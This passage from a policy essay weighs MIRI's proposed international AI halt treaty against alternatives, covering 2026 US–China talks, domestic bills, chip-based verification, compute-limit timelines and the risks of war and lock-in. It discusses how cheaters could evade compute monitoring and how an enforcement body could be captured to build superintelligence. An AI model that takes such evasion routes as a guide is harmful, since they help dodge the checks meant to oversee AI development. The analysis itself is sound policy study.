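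Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

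Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both militaries comply, the agreement restricts only their use of AI, not its capabilities.

Meanwhile, the competition intensified. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told the summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a technology he called "almost completely good" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation'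 of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He was open to moderate safety rules, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

All this counts heavily against a binding halt in the near future. MIRI's treaty is the kind of international regulation Trump refused, and it would be very expensive.

What happened in 2026 is weaker evidence about why a halt is out of reach. Bessent's argument for staying ahead is what Hendrycks and colleagues predict. Trump's worry about lost value has little to do with China, and it makes sense only if the danger is small. Nobody has offered a halt to a president who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so we can't tell from 2026 what such a president would do. A frightening accident could change a leader's mind about the danger within weeks, whereas the rivalry between the United States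 and China will probably last for decades. MIRI is right to have a treaty ready if disbelief is the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle is rivalry, a president convinced of the danger might race harder.

The talks may still be useful for a later halt, since an incident channel and shared testing methods resemble the confidence-building stage that MIRI would start with. But these measures would also be useful to two countries that never intended to stop, so they are little evidence of whether countries are moving toward a halt.

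### Pressure inside the United States

In the US, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". But employees can't commit their employers to a slowdown, and any company can abandon a voluntary accord when it becomes expensive.

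On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes them as saying that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They also wanted shared standards, so that careful companies wouldn't lose out to careless ones. Their proposal is closer to Plan A than to a halt, because the limits would rise.

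A day later Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify. Each such release adds to the capable AI that a later treaty could not control.

Only Congress has a proposal that resembles a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put it forward in September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would make companies suspend advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

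The bill is stricter than MIRI's treaty in one way, since MIRI would eventually allow superintelligence if people learned to build it safely. It is also much narrower, because an American law wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories. MIRI estimates that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months. The bill could matter more as a signal to China, which has little reason to negotiate limits with a country whose companies remain free to ignore them. A domestic law would show that Washington could stop its own companies.

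### Could they check on each other?

The argument that a halt can be verified depends on hardware, since only a few companies make the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. MIRI's team thinks intelligence agencies and police could find most existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, unusual electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblower tips. Inspectors at each declared site would then check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. The US and China would each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to rely on the word of an international official.

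*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues that MIRI's team cites, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. However, engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against an opponent with the resources of a state. Two governments that wanted a halt next month would have to start with cruder methods, such as having inspectors confirm that the computers were switched off.

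Verification also gets harder if China builds its own chip industry, because tracking chips by sales records depends on a concentrated supply chain. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the American chips they can still buy, because they are trying to develop their own, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. American export limits keep the number of chips in China down for now, but they also give China a stronger reason to build factories whose output no American supplier can count. The treaty paper gives this as one reason for acting early.

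An AI company's promise to slow down is hardest to check when outsiders never saw its original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay had happened. Anthropic says it moved the start of training from November to January, but no outsider saw the original date. The writer still believes that something moved, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Governments have no remedy against each other comparable to investors' ability to sue a company over its prospectus.

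An inspector with access to Anthropic's data centres could settle that question by checking whether a large training run was under way. The same inspector would have much more trouble checking Anthropic's second promise, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. A halt would be easier to verify than the milder measures of 2026, since two suspicious governments could check a crude rule such as "no training run above this size" but might never agree on the purpose of an experiment.

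MIRI's treaty still has part of this problem, because it also restricts research into better algorithms, and a handful of talented people doing that research on paper would be very hard to find.

Hendrycks and colleagues want some of the same tools. Their plan to keep AI weapons from terrorists requires governments to know where high-end chips are, and they regard adding location checks to the chips as a manageable technical problem. They are more worried about the open-ended work of enforcing export controls and adapting verification as AI changes. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether great powers would allow their chips to be tracked than about whether tracking is possible.

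### How long would compute limits last?

How long compute limits would work depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which MIRI's team also cites, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose that dangerous AI takes $C$ FLOP to train with present methods, and that the requirement halves every $h$ months. A run at MIRI's unsupervised limit of $10^{22}$ FLOP could then produce dangerous AI after

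$$h \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

The table gives the result in years. The values of $C$ are only examples, because nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI would take.

| Time for the requirement to halve | $C = 10^{24}$ | $C = 10^{26}$ | $C = 10^{28}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 8 months | 4 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 14 months | 8 years | 16 years | 23 years |

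The left-hand column is probably too pessimistic. People already use DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and neither has caused a catastrophe. If the real figure is closer to the middle column, fixed limits would last between six and sixteen years.

That assumes everyone obeys the limit on a single run. A group with sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could secretly train one model for a year and perform about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly fifty times as much as an unsupervised legal run. At the eight-month rate, the group could start nearly four years before the date in the table.

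Supporters of a halt can fairly object that the estimates come from a period when companies were competing to find better algorithms and could test them at enormous scale. A halt would end the largest experiments and scatter many of the researchers. If this halved the pace of progress, every figure in the table would double. Governments could also keep lowering the limits.

The opposing objection is that Ho and colleagues' data ends in 2023, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a hidden team would have help that no earlier researchers had. Based on the same numbers, a treaty that begins in 2029 would also provide less time than one that began in 2025.

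A halt of five to ten years looks technically feasible if governments start soon and monitor chips well. A longer halt depends increasingly on how well they can suppress research, which is the part of the treaty that is hardest to verify and easiest to abuse. This matters to the dispute between MIRI and the others because the length of halt needed depends on how long alignment will take. Someone who thinks alignment needs fifty more years rather than five has to worry more about algorithmic progress and believe that a much more intrusive regime can work. The people with the strongest reason to want a halt therefore also need the version that is hardest to enforce.

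### War over enforcement

Even a feasible halt could be the wrong choice if it led to war or permanent tyranny. The documents differ on which strategies carry these risks.

| Document | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Low under a halt, High under a national project or threats of sabotage | Mid under a halt, High under a national project |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any bid for dominance invites attack, so states should agree on red lines | Comes mainly from one state's monopoly on superintelligence |
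| *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* | Counts mainly against Strategic Advantage | Second priority, after preventing extinction |
| *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* | Rivals might threaten strikes against a purely American project | The leading country might become a dictatorship, which is a main reason to share control |

Hendrycks and colleagues give two historical examples of states that considered attacking before a rival grew too strong. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their weapons. This is reassuring about the risk of a war over AI, but it also suggests that a halt would be hard to enforce.

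MIRI's coalition would face this problem mainly with its two most powerful members. The US and China together could probably stop a small country's project without much fighting. But neither could safely bomb the other's data centres, and under the draft treaty each would have a veto over the coalition's decisions. The halt between them would therefore rest on something very like deterrence by sabotage. The halt should still be safer, because inspectors could investigate a suspicious site before anyone attacked it. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to create in September could also help if they used it to explain activity that looked like cheating.

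The length of a halt matters here as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt carries a 0.5% chance of war each year and deterrence carries a 3% chance. Over forty years of a halt the risk adds up to

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%,$$

which is more than the 14% that comes from five years of deterrence. Barnett and Scher's Low rating may be right for any given year and still understate the risk of a halt that lasts for two generations. This would favour deterrence only if it led to something safe after five years. If the two countries had to keep threatening each other for all forty, the risk of war under deterrence would be about 70%.

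### Lock-in through the enforcers

MIRI claims that its treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the present course. Whether that is true depends on what the enforcers would control. A body that can only switch chips off has much less power than a government with an obedient superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that such a government could use AI surveillance to create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". The enforcers of a halt wouldn't have a superintelligence, but current AI is already useful for surveillance, and they would have legal reasons to watch researchers closely.

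The danger grows if one body also holds the chips. Whoever captured it could keep everyone else's machines switched off while using its own to build superintelligence, so a single takeover could cause both lock-in and a breakout from the halt. Leaving the chips with many owners and letting the US and China verify compliance independently both reduce that risk, but they make enforcement slower. Neither measure helps smaller countries, which would have to live for decades under rules that only the US and China could change. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification systems need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

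Whether lock-in should reverse the ranking depends on how bad it is compared with extinction, and here alignment difficulty comes back in. Let $w$ be the harm of lock-in as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Suppose a halt carries a 10% risk of lock-in and the best alternative carries 5%. If alignment is hard, the risk of extinction might be 10% with a halt and 50% without one, and the halt is better when

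$$0.10 + 0.10w < 0.50 + 0.05w,$$

which means when $w$ is below 8. Almost everyone would agree that it is, since few people think a permanent dictatorship is eight times as bad as the end of humanity. If alignment is easy, the two risks of extinction might be 2% and 3%. The halt is then better only when $w$ is below 0.2, and many people would put it higher than that.

These numbers are also invented, and the calculation is unnecessary for anyone who shares MIRI's view that a halt carries less risk of lock-in than the alternatives. But it explains why Forethought, which is relatively hopeful about alignment, devotes so much of its proposal to voting shares and kill switches, while MIRI thinks a halt is worth creating a powerful enforcement body.
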